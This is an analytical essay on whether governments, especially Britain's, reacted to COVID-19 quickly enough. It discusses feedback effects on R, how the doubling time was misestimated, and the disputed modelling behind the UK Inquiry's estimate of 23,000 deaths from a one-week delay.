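Martin called his explanation the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a joke in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero*. The Latin means "We who are about to die don't want to". He proposed that governments and individuals consistently react to danger in the short term, more strongly than many people had suspected, and that the reaction fades when the threat is no longer imminent. It works like a brake and does not require anyone to plan ahead.

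Martin used the effect to explain why R stayed close to 1 for months in the United States, which had no coordinated national response. A fixed amount of caution could have brought R down from between 3 and 4 to almost any lower value, so it would be a strange coincidence if that value happened to be 1. He thought a feedback loop was a more likely explanation, an idea that other bloggers had also discussed.

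Suppose each patient would infect three others if everyone behaved normally. As cases rise, people hear about full hospitals and start to stay at home, and governments close things. Once these changes prevent more than two thirds of transmission, R, the average number of people each patient infects, drops below 1 and cases fall. The news improves, people go out again, and governments relax the rules. R then climbs back above 1, cases rise, and the cycle starts again. Cases stay level only when R is exactly 1, because then nobody has a new reason to become more or less careful.

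In practice R swings around 1 instead of settling there. Deaths lag infections, so people become cautious late and stay cautious for longer than the current number of infections would justify. According to a comment left under Martin's post five weeks after an earlier update, the American R had completed one full cycle around 1.

However, R can stay at 1 with a hundred deaths a day or with two thousand, depending on how bad things have to get before people change their behaviour. As more people become immune, the others can also relax a little without cases rising. If a fifth of the population is immune, the others need to prevent only about 58 per cent of transmission to hold R at 1, rather than 67 per cent. Martin expected countries that relied on the loop alone to see their hospitals struggle and to end up with partial herd immunity, where enough people are immune to slow the virus but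 not to stop it without some continued caution.

Martin argues that the late response would have worked very well against a much less contagious virus and would have been inadequate against a much more contagious one. Martin gives values of R between 0.6 and 0.8 for the European lockdowns and 0.4 for Wuhan. If R began at about 3.5, a European lockdown cut it by roughly 80 per cent. The same cut would bring a virus with an initial R of 2 down to 0.4, but one with an initial R of 8 only to 1.6, and that epidemic would keep growing. The outcome therefore depended partly on how contagious the virus happened to be, which makes it a poor guide to the quality of the institutions.

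There is decent evidence that the loop exists. Footfall dropped before governments ordered lockdowns, and also in places that never ordered one. Martin suggested that 2020 might be the first time such a loop had formed during a major disaster, because earlier populations had much less information about the current danger, but the record of 1918 makes that doubtful. Markel and colleagues found that 14 cities closed their schools twice and one closed them three times. In cities with two peaks, deaths fell after officials imposed measures and typically rose after they lifted them. No city had its second peak while its first measures were still in force. Bootsma and Ferguson's analysis suggests that individuals also reduced their contacts in response to high mortality.

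How much of this reaction was institutional is hard to determine, because closures and private caution came at about the same time in 2020, as they had in 1918. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told CIDRAP News that this uncertainty weakened the case for the 1918 measures, since people often don't do what officials recommend. Hatchett replied that the outcome mattered more than whether official measures or private caution had produced it. Hatchett has a point for a health department choosing a policy, but Osterholm's doubt matters a great deal when judging how fast institutions react, because the government doesn't deserve credit for a fall in infections caused by private fear.

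A commenter on Martin's post added that people who isolate also protect themselves, so isolation happened to serve both self-interest and the public interest. On this view, the effect was absent from most governments in January and February because nobody yet felt personally at risk. This explanation fits the timing well, and it means the reaction depended on a fairly unusual feature of infectious disease.

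### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) described the forecasting error that Martin later found in himself. Schubert argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how much others will do to prevent them, as if everyone were sleepwalking into the catastrophe. One of his examples is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because many stored the year as two digits. He argued that there could have been serious failures if people had not worked to prevent them.

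He gave two reasons for the bias. It's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, while a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. If people heed a warning and avert the harm, it can later look like a failed prediction. The British modellers' figure of more than 500,000 deaths is easy to misread this way. It helped make the case for restrictions, so the lower death toll that followed isn't evidence that the modellers were wrong.

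Commenters on Schubert's post offered the outbreak of the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008 as cases where people failed to react in time. Schubert answered that the bias is only one consideration among several, and he later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast, be too hard to see, or seem less urgent than other concerns. Conflicts or free riding may stop people from acting together, and the problem may be technically harder than they first thought.

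These conditions fit early 2020 quite well. In February, few people in Europe could see the virus spreading around them because their countries tested so little, and voters had more immediate concerns. By mid-March the virus itself had not changed, but people could see what was happening in Italian hospitals. If Schubert is right, the same institutions could do almost nothing one month and act drastically the next, and both the pessimists and the optimists could find good evidence in the same country.

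Schubert's argument lacks a proper sample. One commenter pointed out that testing the idea would require a representative set of past warnings and a record of how each turned out, which is difficult to assemble. Without one, each side can list the disasters that suit it. The lockdowns are a good example for Schubert, but only one, and people began to act on a large scale only when the danger was already close.

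### Strong or fast

The forecasts that Martin discusses were about how many people would catch the virus or die, whether R would fall below 1, and whether people would obey a lockdown, not about dates. Governments could prove all of them wrong and still act weeks late, and Britain more or less did. Martin credits its response with bringing R well below 1, but in the same passage he calls it "badly delayed". He also says that most western European governments responded slowly and that their preparation was even worse. Strictly, he claims only that the reaction was stronger than he and others had expected, and the failed forecasts support that claim well.

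Beating a low expectation is also a weak kind of success. If a forecaster expects a government to do nothing and it acts three weeks late, the forecaster was wrong, but people still die because of the delay. Whether the reaction was adequate depends on how fast the virus was spreading, not on what forecasters expected.

The argument from precedent has a similar weakness. Governments in 2020 had laboratory tests, instant communication and the published history of 1918, so they should have been able to beat the cities of that year. That history had also led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to recommend, in February 2007, that communities start their measures when the first outbreak of a pandemic influenza strain was confirmed in their state or metropolitan region, as Markel and colleagues reported. The advice was for influenza in the United States, but its reasoning, that early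 action matters because epidemics grow exponentially, applied equally to COVID-19. Britain already had hundreds of confirmed cases when it asked the general public to keep its distance, which was late by the standard experts had drawn from the 1918 pandemic.

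## The case that the reaction was slow

People who call the reaction slow compare it with the growth of the epidemic. Three weeks is quick for a government that has to invent a policy, but infections that double every three days multiply 128-fold in that time. How much the epidemic grows during a delay depends on the doubling time, which British scientific advisers overestimated until about 20 March 2020.

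### What a delay costs

If N cases double every T days, a government that acts after t days faces N × 2^(t/T) cases, and one that acts d days later faces N × 2^((t + d)/T). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the cost of the delay:

growth during the delay = 2^(d/T)

N and t cancel out, so a week's delay multiplies infections by the same factor whether ten people have the virus or ten thousand, though it adds far more infections when ten thousand have it. If T is three days, a week's delay multiplies infections by about 5, ten days by about 10 and two weeks by about 25. The formula applies to anything that doubles at a steady rate, including some measures of AI capability.

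The effects of successive delays multiply. If infections double every three days, and a laboratory, a committee and a ministry each take just three days longer than they need to, infections grow eightfold over the combined delay.

Extra hospital beds don't make up for much lost time. Pellis and colleagues pointed out that doubling a country's hospital capacity gives it only three more days. On 16 March SAGE expected the number of intensive care beds to rise by 20 per cent or more, according to *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020). At a three-day doubling time, a 20 per cent increase gives about 19 hours.

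The result is sensitive to T, the doubling time. Pellis and colleagues estimated European doubling times of 2.2 to 4.3 days, at which a week's delay multiplied infections by about 3 to 9. Most of the early literature gave five to seven days, at which a week's delay would multiply infections by only 2 to 2.6. By 29 March British planners were using 3.3 days, according to the *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* (2020). About three days is therefore a fair figure for western Europe before restrictions.

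Countries could have estimated T even with poor testing. If a country consistently finds one infection in ten, its count is far too low but doubles as fast as the true number of infections. The estimate goes wrong when the share of infections found changes, and a falling share makes the epidemic look slower than it is.

### Where the time went

To slow an epidemic, a government has to detect it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. More time passes before the effect is visible.

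Detection was slow in Britain. Pellis and colleagues estimated that patients took an average of about five days to develop symptoms, and those who needed hospital took about five more to get there. Community testing ended on 13 March, so hospitals then found most cases. The data took another five to seven days to reach the modellers, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020). The modellers were therefore seeing infections from 15 to 17 days earlier. With a three-day doubling time, new infections grow 32- to 51-fold over such a delay.

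In theory, faster testing would have helped a great deal. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulated outbreak in which restrictions tighten automatically as the case count rises. Basing the restrictions on rapid public tests with a two-day delay, rather than on hospital tests with a 14-day delay, cut total cases by 80 per cent and the average level of restrictions by 6.7 per cent. Real governments don't adjust their rules this smoothly, so the exact figures mean little, but on 13 March Britain moved towards relying on the slower hospital tests.

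The decision took longer. The lockdown came 21 days after the modellers' assessment of 2 March, enough time for the epidemic to double seven times. Ministers were only partly responsible for that delay. On 13 March SAGE saw "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" household isolation to manage the epidemic curve, though it expected minor gains from going early and supported starting as soon as was practical. Its members also agreed unanimously that complete suppression would lead to a second peak once measures were relaxed. Some of the delay was therefore deliberate, because the advisers were trying to shape a wave of infections that they did not think Britain could avoid.

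Execution was the quickest part of the reaction. The legal text came three days after the announcement of 23 March, enough time for the epidemic to double once at most, and many people had already changed their behaviour. Footfall in London's transport hubs fell by 80 to 90 per cent over the weekend before the lockdown, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020).

The final lag is the time between imposing a measure and seeing its effects. If the measure is strong enough, this lag adds no infections, because transmission falls at once. But people who caught the virus earlier keep arriving in hospital, and a government can't yet tell whether a weaker measure has worked. According to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), SAGE expected on 18 March to have reliable data on the existing measures in two to three weeks. It recognised that this would be too late to guide further decisions, because hospitals would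 probably come under significant pressure within that time.

Downing Street understood that measures had to come early. Messages published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) show that on 14 March Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, wrote that they were needed roughly two to three weeks before the crunch point. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, broadly agreed. But how much the epidemic would grow in those weeks depended on its doubling time, which the advisers had wrong.

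Four days later Whitty sent the prime minister a paper on London, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has also published it. London had 800 intensive care beds and more than 100 COVID-19 patients in them. Whitty assumed that numbers doubled every five to six days and expected the beds to run out in 15 days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, so the beds would run out in nine days if numbers doubled every three days.

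Combining the paper's figures with Cummings's two to three weeks makes the error look worse. If intensive care patients double every five and a half days, London has to act before it has between 57 and 137 of them, but if they double every three days, the range falls to between 6 and 32. London had just over 100, which seemed close to the last safe moment at the slower rate. At the faster rate, that moment had passed at least five days earlier. London did not run out of intensive care beds, probably because hospitals added beds and people had already begun to avoid one another.

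Deaths are an even later signal, about seven doublings behind infections if the lag is three weeks and the doubling time T is three days. If one infected person in a hundred dies and a country records ten deaths today, about 1,000 people caught the virus on the day three weeks earlier, and about 128,000 are catching it today. A minister who assumed a six-day doubling time would estimate about 11,000 infections today.

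### A slower or faster virus

The reproduction number, R, and the doubling time are connected through the time between successive infections. Call that time G. If each patient infects R others and does so G days after catching the virus, new infections multiply by R every G days, and by R^(t/G) in t days. The doubling time is the value of t at which that factor equals 2:

T = G × ln 2 / ln R

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A delay of d days therefore multiplies infections by R^(d/G). The formula is simplified, because patients infect others at varying times, but it is good enough for comparing viruses.

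Six days is a reasonable value for G. A table by SAGE's secretariat, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2024), assumes an R of 2.4 and a doubling time of 4.6 days, which imply a G of 5.8. A modelling paper, *UK predictions for SAGE*, gives an R of about 4.5 and daily growth of about 0.25, which imply a G of 6.0. The two sources differ on how contagious the virus was, but imply nearly the same time between infections.

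Martin claims in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* that the same response would have "worked perfectly" at an R of 1.5 to 2 but been inadequate at 8. The formula lets us test this. The table applies the European lockdowns' cut of roughly 80 per cent to each virus after a three-week delay, ignoring immunity.

| R without controls | Doubling time in days | Growth in a one-week delay | Growth in a three-week delay | R during lockdown | Days of lockdown to undo the three weeks |
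|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.3 | 1.6-fold | 4-fold | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.2-fold | 11-fold | 0.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.6-fold | 47-fold | 0.6 | 45 |
| 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.3-fold | 80-fold | 0.7 | 74 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 11-fold | 1,450-fold | 1.6 | never |

Martin's claim holds up well. Against the less contagious viruses, a government that acted three weeks late could undo the damage in about one to two weeks. "Perfectly" is a little too strong, since the delay would still multiply infections by 4 to 11. At an R of 8, acting sooner would only postpone the problem, because cutting R by 80 per cent stops growth only if it starts below 5.

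The table assumes that governments react equally late to every virus. If they instead wait for hospitals to fill, a slower-spreading virus takes longer to alarm them, and the lockdown comes later in the year. But infections would still grow less between the alarm and the lockdown order, which is the part of the delay that causes the harm.

A three-week delay was slow against COVID-19 but might have been tolerable against a virus with an R of 1.5. Governments had some control over how late they acted but almost no control over how contagious the virus was, so institutions should be judged on whether they found out how fast it was spreading and adjusted their pace.

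### How British advisers revised their estimate

Britain was late to find out how serious its epidemic was. On 13 March, the modellers noticed more cases than they had expected and attributed the difference to the lag in their data. SAGE still thought the epidemic was on broadly the same trajectory. Three days later, SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days.

Some scientists were already using shorter figures. *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020) reports that Neil Ferguson gave a new baseline of 4.3 days on 17 March. Yet the next day SAGE, with Ferguson taking part by phone, still considered five to seven days reasonable.

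The first big revision came on 20 March, at a meeting of the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O. Pellis and colleagues presented evidence that British cases were doubling about every three days, and a team at Public Health England had separately reached the same figure. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), issued that day, put the doubling time of intensive care cases at three to five days. The committee could no longer rule out an R above 3. On 23 March, SAGE adopted a doubling time of three to four days for intensive care patients.

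| Date in March 2020 | Doubling time used, in days | Growth in a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 5 to 6 | 2.2- to 2.6-fold |
| 18 March | 5 to 7 | 2- to 2.6-fold |
| 20 March | 3 to 5 (intensive care) | 2.6- to 5-fold |
| 23 March | 3 to 4 (intensive care) | 3.4- to 5-fold |
| 29 March | 3.3 | 4.4-fold |

Accounts of these dates differ. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and the chair of SAGE, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE had changed its advice when the modellers saw a doubling time of three days, which he placed in mid-March. The blog julesandjames (2023) quotes this testimony and argues in another post that SAGE's minutes date the revision to 23 March.

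The minutes mostly support the blog, although the modelling committee had changed its position three days earlier. On 16 March SAGE did call for additional social distancing "as soon as possible", but it cited accumulating data, including data on critical care capacity, and still estimated a doubling time of five to six days. Vallance seems to have treated two separate changes of mind as one.

The long estimate of the doubling time lasted so long partly because the British data were thin. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Nowcasting ICU Demand in England* (2020) used records of early British patients to estimate a doubling time of seven days, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.8 to 41.4 days. An interval that wide could hardly show that the long estimate was wrong, and the central estimate happened to agree with the figures from China.

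But better evidence was available. On 18 March SAGE agreed that British cases were growing at broadly the same rate as Italy's. According to Pellis and colleagues, Italian cases had been doubling in just over three days in late February, so SAGE's comparison implied a shorter doubling time than the one it was using. Pellis and colleagues blame the longer figure on the influence of early estimates from established research groups and prestigious journals. One analysis of Chinese data had found a short doubling time as early as January, but it had appeared only as a preprint, not yet peer reviewed.

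The mistake made waiting seem less harmful than it was. An adviser who believes the epidemic is doubling every six days expects a week's delay to slightly more than double it, which may seem acceptable in return for better information. If it is doubling every three days, the same delay makes it five times as large. After the revision, the government moved quickly, closing pubs and restaurants on 20 March and ordering the lockdown three days later. Pellis and colleagues say their results provided key evidence for both decisions. They are describing their own influence, and they acknowledge that pressure for a lockdown was already mounting, but the timing makes their account plausible.

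On this reading, Britain's leaders were slow partly because their experts underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. This excuses individual ministers more than it excuses the system, since SAGE existed to get such estimates right. BBC News reported that key advisers later admitted the error. Vallance said they had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

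### Underestimating exponential growth

People who know the right doubling time may still not grasp its consequences. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s as exponential growth bias, the tendency to project exponential growth as nearly a straight line. Earlier experiments found it even in people with good mathematical training and in people offered money for a correct answer.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies that tested American adults for the bias in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7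 per cent. They missed how quickly the outbreak was accelerating, though they did not think it was small. Conservatives underestimated the growth by more than liberals did.

In the second study, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of participants that many people make this mistake and that American cases were doubling every three days. This group's guesses curved upwards more, and they supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if the instruction had no effect). A weakness of the design is that the instruction also gave this group an alarming fact the others did not get.

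The third study fixed this by telling all participants the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then asking them to predict the number 15 days ahead. One group gave only a final figure, while the other first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The correct answer was five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. The group that worked in steps gave final estimates 173 per cent higher and was also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Since both groups had the same facts, the difference came from how they worked through them.

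The effect on people's estimates was large and highly significant. The evidence that it changed their opinions is weaker, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone stayed at home. The participants were volunteers on a paid survey site, so the results may not apply to ministers. Still, people close to the British decisions seem to have had the same difficulty, since Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that getting the point about doubling across "was not always straightforward".

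The bias can't explain the modellers' mistake, since epidemiologists calculate with exponential growth all the time. The modellers correctly assumed exponential growth but overestimated the doubling time. If a minister expects linear growth and has advisers who make this mistake, he will underestimate the danger more than either error alone would cause.

### What the formula leaves out

The delay formula assumes that growth continues unchecked until the government acts. But in Britain, people had already reduced their contacts in the week before the lockdown, out of fear and because of the advice of 16 March. A three-day doubling time gives a fivefold increase over a week, which is best treated as an upper estimate for the week before the lockdown.

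The doubling time also varied among Japanese prefectures in February and March, according to *Long Diagnostic Delay with Unknown Transmission Route*. *Heterogeneity in the Effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions During the First SARS-CoV2 Wave* estimates that the doubling time in the United States had lengthened to about 24 days after 40 days at the strictest level of policy, but not every region improved.

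A national lockdown can come later in one city's epidemic than in another's. SAGE thought London's epidemic was one to two weeks ahead of the rest of the country's. At a three-day doubling time, that means London had 5 to 25 times as many infections per person as the rest of Britain when the lockdown came on 23 March.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate a single figure for the harm of delay worldwide. Each country's epidemic began separately, and where the virus has not yet arrived, there are no infections for a delay to multiply. A government there can still waste weeks it needed for preparation, but the formula doesn't measure that loss. The argument that the reaction was slow is therefore strongest for countries like Italy and Britain, where the virus was already spreading widely.

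European lockdowns came late but still brought R below 1 and reversed weeks of growth. The delay led to more illness and death than earlier action would have, and it took longer to bring infections down because they fell much more slowly than they had risen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

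## What one week of delay cost in lives

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that if England had locked down a week before 23 March 2020, about 23,000 fewer people would have died there in the first wave, a reduction of 48 per cent. This estimate comes from a single model. The statistics regulator has since objected to how the inquiry described it, and some statisticians think the model can't support any such figure.

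The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advice of 16 March had come sooner. The inquiry did not regard the lockdown itself as a mistake. In her statement, Hallett said that by the time the four governments imposed it, they had no choice because of their own acts and omissions.

Autumn 2020 provides some evidence that early, limited measures can replace a lockdown. Scotland quickly imposed strict local restrictions, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. England relied on weaker rules and locked down again on 5 November. But both countries had much better testing by then than in spring, so this is only weak evidence about what advice could have achieved in March.

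The figure of 23,000 covers deaths up to 1 July 2020. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the inquiry's report does not claim that an earlier lockdown would have lowered the death toll of the whole pandemic, which had reached 227,000 in the UK by 2023. Too many later events affected that toll.

### The model behind the number

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, reconstructed England's first two waves with a compartmental model. In such a model, people move at estimated rates between groups, such as those who can still catch the virus, those who are infectious and those who have recovered. The researchers modelled each of England's seven health service regions separately and divided the population by age. They treated care homes as a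 separate setting and followed patients through general wards and intensive care.

They fitted the model to many kinds of data at once, including deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys of blood donors. Records of 17,702 hospital patients helped them estimate how long people spent at each stage of treatment and how likely they were to die. Each source has its own bias, so fitting the model to all of them makes its results less likely to reflect the bias of any one.

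In the fitted model, R was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in mid-April, halfway through the lockdown. Knock and colleagues then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier and a week later.

| Start of the lockdown | Estimated first-wave deaths in England | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

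The inquiry's figure of 23,000 is the difference between the first two rows. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability if the model is right. If we treat the 48,600 as fixed, the interval for the earlier lockdown implies a saving of about 10,000 to 33,000 lives, or 21 to 67 per cent of the total. In the model, then, locking down earlier clearly saves lives, but the number saved is uncertain by a factor of about three.

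Another week of waiting would have led to about 84,000 more deaths, far more than an earlier start would have prevented, because each further week of growth starts from a larger epidemic. Knock and colleagues estimated that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country. A lockdown a week later would have raised deaths by 117 per cent in London but by 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire, although the regional figures are very uncertain.

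In the model, extending the first lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by 2 December, or roughly 4,000 for each extra week. Starting it a week earlier would have prevented more than five times as many deaths as each extra week at the end, so a government that acts late would have to stay locked down much longer to make up for the delay.

Some of the people whom an earlier lockdown saved in the model might still have caught the virus in the autumn. Knock and colleagues noted that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, though earlier autumn restrictions could have prevented it. Even with the actual lockdown date, immunity was low. By early December the share of people who had ever caught the virus ranged from about 8 per cent in the South West to 22 per cent in London. Britain began vaccinating that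 month, so delaying an infection gave some chance of preventing it altogether.

### The regulator's objection

In early 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates the use of official statistics in the UK, wrote to the inquiry about its executive summary. The summary said that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%". The regulator thought this wording overstated the certainty of the result and could mislead the public. It stressed that it was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions about when the government should have acted.

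The letter also raised a more serious problem about what the model had simulated. The executive summary described a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March. Neil Ferguson, who had worked on the model and given evidence about it to the inquiry, confirmed to the regulator that the simulation had moved both the lockdown, from 23 to 16 March, and the voluntary measures, from 16 to 9 March. The regulator acknowledged that this was not explicit in the published paper.

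So the 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by starting the whole sequence of advice and compulsion a week late, rather than the legal order alone. In the executive summary's scenario, people would have behaved as they did until 16 March and then gone straight into lockdown. That would probably have saved fewer lives, because the epidemic would have grown almost unchecked for another week before anyone asked the public to keep its distance.

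Ben Connah, secretary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, replied on 19 February in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). He accepted that "established" was too definitive and said the main report used more careful language, such as "estimated" and "could have". He also promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. But he kept the finding on timing, because Hallett had based it on all the evidence she received and had used the model only to illustrate it. On the voluntary measures, he wrote that the paper had not made the scenario clear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position".

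Connah's answer deals well with the wording but not with the scenario. Admitting that an estimate is uncertain doesn't help if the estimate is for a different scenario. The inquiry can still reasonably hold that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives, since its witnesses broadly agreed on that, but it has no model in which issuing the order a week late results in 23,000 additional deaths.

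### Other estimates

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, got a broadly similar answer with a much simpler method. They used official counts of confirmed cases and deaths in England up to 1 June 2020 and simulated introducing the measures one or two weeks earlier. Acting one week earlier would have meant about 21,000 fewer deaths in hospital and 34,000 fewer in total. Acting two weeks earlier would have meant 26,000 fewer in hospital and 43,000 fewer in total.

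In the simulation, moving the lockdown a second week earlier prevents far fewer additional deaths than the first week did, because most of the deaths have already been prevented. The number of deaths caused by a week of delay therefore depends on how late a government already is. Delay adds few deaths at first and then many, which makes its harm easy to misjudge while it is happening.

Arnold and colleagues also estimated that acting a week earlier could have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. By that estimate, each day of delay added nearly five days of lockdown, because infections fell much more slowly than they had risen. The estimate quantifies the inquiry's suggestion that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown, and it weakens the idea that ministers were sparing the public a long closure by waiting.

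The two English studies agree less on how strongly infections respond to timing. Arnold and colleagues found that acting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93 per cent, or a factor of almost four for each week. That is fairly close to the delay formula's fivefold weekly growth for a three-day doubling time. In the model of Knock and colleagues, a week changes deaths by a factor of only about two, which looks low if the whole sequence of measures moved a week earlier.

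*Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* describes a similar experiment for the United States and Britain. It dates the start of the American response to 13 March, when the United States declared a national emergency, and the British one to 20 March, when schools and public facilities began to close. R then declined steadily in both countries. To simulate earlier action, the researchers started that decline five days sooner and kept its daily pace the same. Because they shifted R directly, the legal lockdown plays no part in the calculation.

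### Whether infections were already falling

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, and several colleagues argue that new infections in England were falling before the lockdown began. If they are right, the lockdown order did not start the decline, and a model in which it did is a poor guide to what an earlier order would have achieved.

People usually credit lockdowns because in one country after another, cases and deaths rose until the government locked down and then fell. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, reply that this pattern was bound to appear whatever lockdowns did. No government would take such a drastic step while cases were falling, and every wave eventually declines. Deaths also lag weeks behind infections, so they would have kept rising for a while even if the earlier measures had already worked.

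Counting back from the peak in deaths can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the lockdown order. British deaths had peaked by 10 April, as Wood and colleagues pointed out in a talk on the fifth anniversary of that date. In the distribution they use, the time from infection to death has a mean of 26 days and a median of 23, which puts the peak in infections between 15 and 18 March, before the lockdown. But the lag varies a great deal between patients, and its most common value is only about 19 days, which gives 22 March.

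Wood therefore uses deconvolution, a method that works backwards from the whole curve of deaths:

expected deaths on day t = Σ F(t − d) × π(d)

Here F(t − d) is the number of people who caught a fatal infection d days before day t, π(d) is the probability that a fatal infection takes d days to kill, and the sum runs over all lags. The method fits a smooth curve F to the daily deaths in English hospitals. As a check, the researchers gave each inferred infection a random lag and confirmed that the simulated deaths resembled the real ones. The curve for England peaks before the lockdown, and R is below 1 when the lockdown starts.

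Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, argued that Wood got this result by assuming a much longer time from infection to death than a rival analysis from Imperial College London did. Wood and colleagues answer that both analyses took essentially the same distribution from the same source. The result still depends on the lag, because the shortest estimate mentioned earlier, 18 days, would put the peak of infections almost exactly at the lockdown. That estimate is probably too low.

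The best independent evidence for Wood and colleagues' claim that infections fell before the lockdown comes from REACT-2, a large survey that doesn't rely on deaths. It tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who tested positive when their symptoms had begun. Wood and colleagues moved those dates back by 5.8 days, the average time from infection to first symptoms, and found a peak in infections slightly earlier than the one they had estimated from deaths. People can misremember dates or mistake a winter cold for COVID-19, and the survey does seem to show too many cases very early on, but Wood and colleagues argue that there were too few of these mistaken cases to account for the drop before the lockdown.

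Wood and colleagues also applied the method to nine other European countries with good records of the day of each death. Before the first lockdown, R was clearly below 1 only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. It was typically close to 1 elsewhere, and in Belgium it was still well above 1, so the results don't support the claim that lockdowns always came after the peak. They accept that lockdowns pushed infections down faster. Sweden, which never issued a full stay-at-home order, and Switzerland, which stayed relatively open after its first lockdown, had broader waves with several smaller peaks when they did not lock down.

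### Rebuilding the model

Knock and colleagues had found the opposite for England. In their model, R was well above 1 in every region just before the lockdown, and only national lockdowns brought it consistently below 1. Wood suspected that this result came from an assumption in the model. The model represents changes in people's contacts as straight lines that can bend only on 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements. The dates include 16 March, when the government advised people to work from home, but not 13 March, when people with symptoms were asked to isolate themselves, or 20 March, when schools, pubs and restaurants closed.

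Straight lines fit R especially poorly after a lockdown begins. R is an average over infections rather than over people. At first most infections are among people confined to their homes, who soon have no one left at home to infect, so R drops sharply. Key workers still go out and infect others at a higher rate, so their share of all infections grows and the average slowly rises again. A straight line can't follow a drop and then a rise, so the fitting procedure has to compensate elsewhere, possibly by placing the decline too late.

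In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) tested this by rebuilding the model from its December 2020 version. They replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve whose shape came mostly from the data. They also changed the incubation period and the time from first symptoms to hospital so that both matched the studies Knock and colleagues had cited for them. They left out routine test results because access to tests kept changing. In the rebuilt model, R was probably below 1, and infections were declining substantially, some days before the lockdown.

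Since Wood and Wit changed several things at once, we can't attribute the whole reversal to the straight lines. But Wood had earlier rebuilt another Imperial College model, in which R stayed constant throughout a lockdown, and letting R vary moved the peak to before the lockdown there too. Knock and colleagues wrote that their finding about national lockdowns agreed with other British studies, but that agreement is less reassuring if the answer is also built into the other models. Wood and colleagues point out that one of them, from a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge, kept people's contact rate constant until the lockdown, which makes infections surge up to that date whatever really happened.

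Wood and Wit went further and concluded that there is "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates. A model fitted to data can describe the past well even if some of its parts are wrong, but there are no data to correct its simulation of a lockdown that never happened, so every part has to be right. Knock and colleagues' model leaves out transmission inside hospitals, which later proved to be a large source of infections. It also doesn't separate the effect of restrictions from that of the weather or other changes in the same weeks.

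This criticism seems right about the precision of the 23,000 figure, but too strong as a reason to ignore it. Any estimate of deaths caused by delay has to simulate something that never happened, so if we rejected all such estimates, nobody could say that delay causes deaths. The general result that fewer people die if growth stops sooner needs far weaker assumptions than the exact figure does. Wood's own reconstruction also assumes that infections change smoothly from day to day, which could in principle make a sudden turn on 23 March look gentler and earlier. His tests suggested that this did not distort the dates much.

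Infections in England had probably stopped growing, or nearly stopped, by the time the legal order took effect, which fits the steep fall in footfall in London before the lockdown. Random testing could have settled the question. By 20 March, British laboratories could process more than 6,000 tests a day, and Wood and colleagues estimate that a fraction of them would have been enough for a useful random survey, but the first random samples dated from 25 April.

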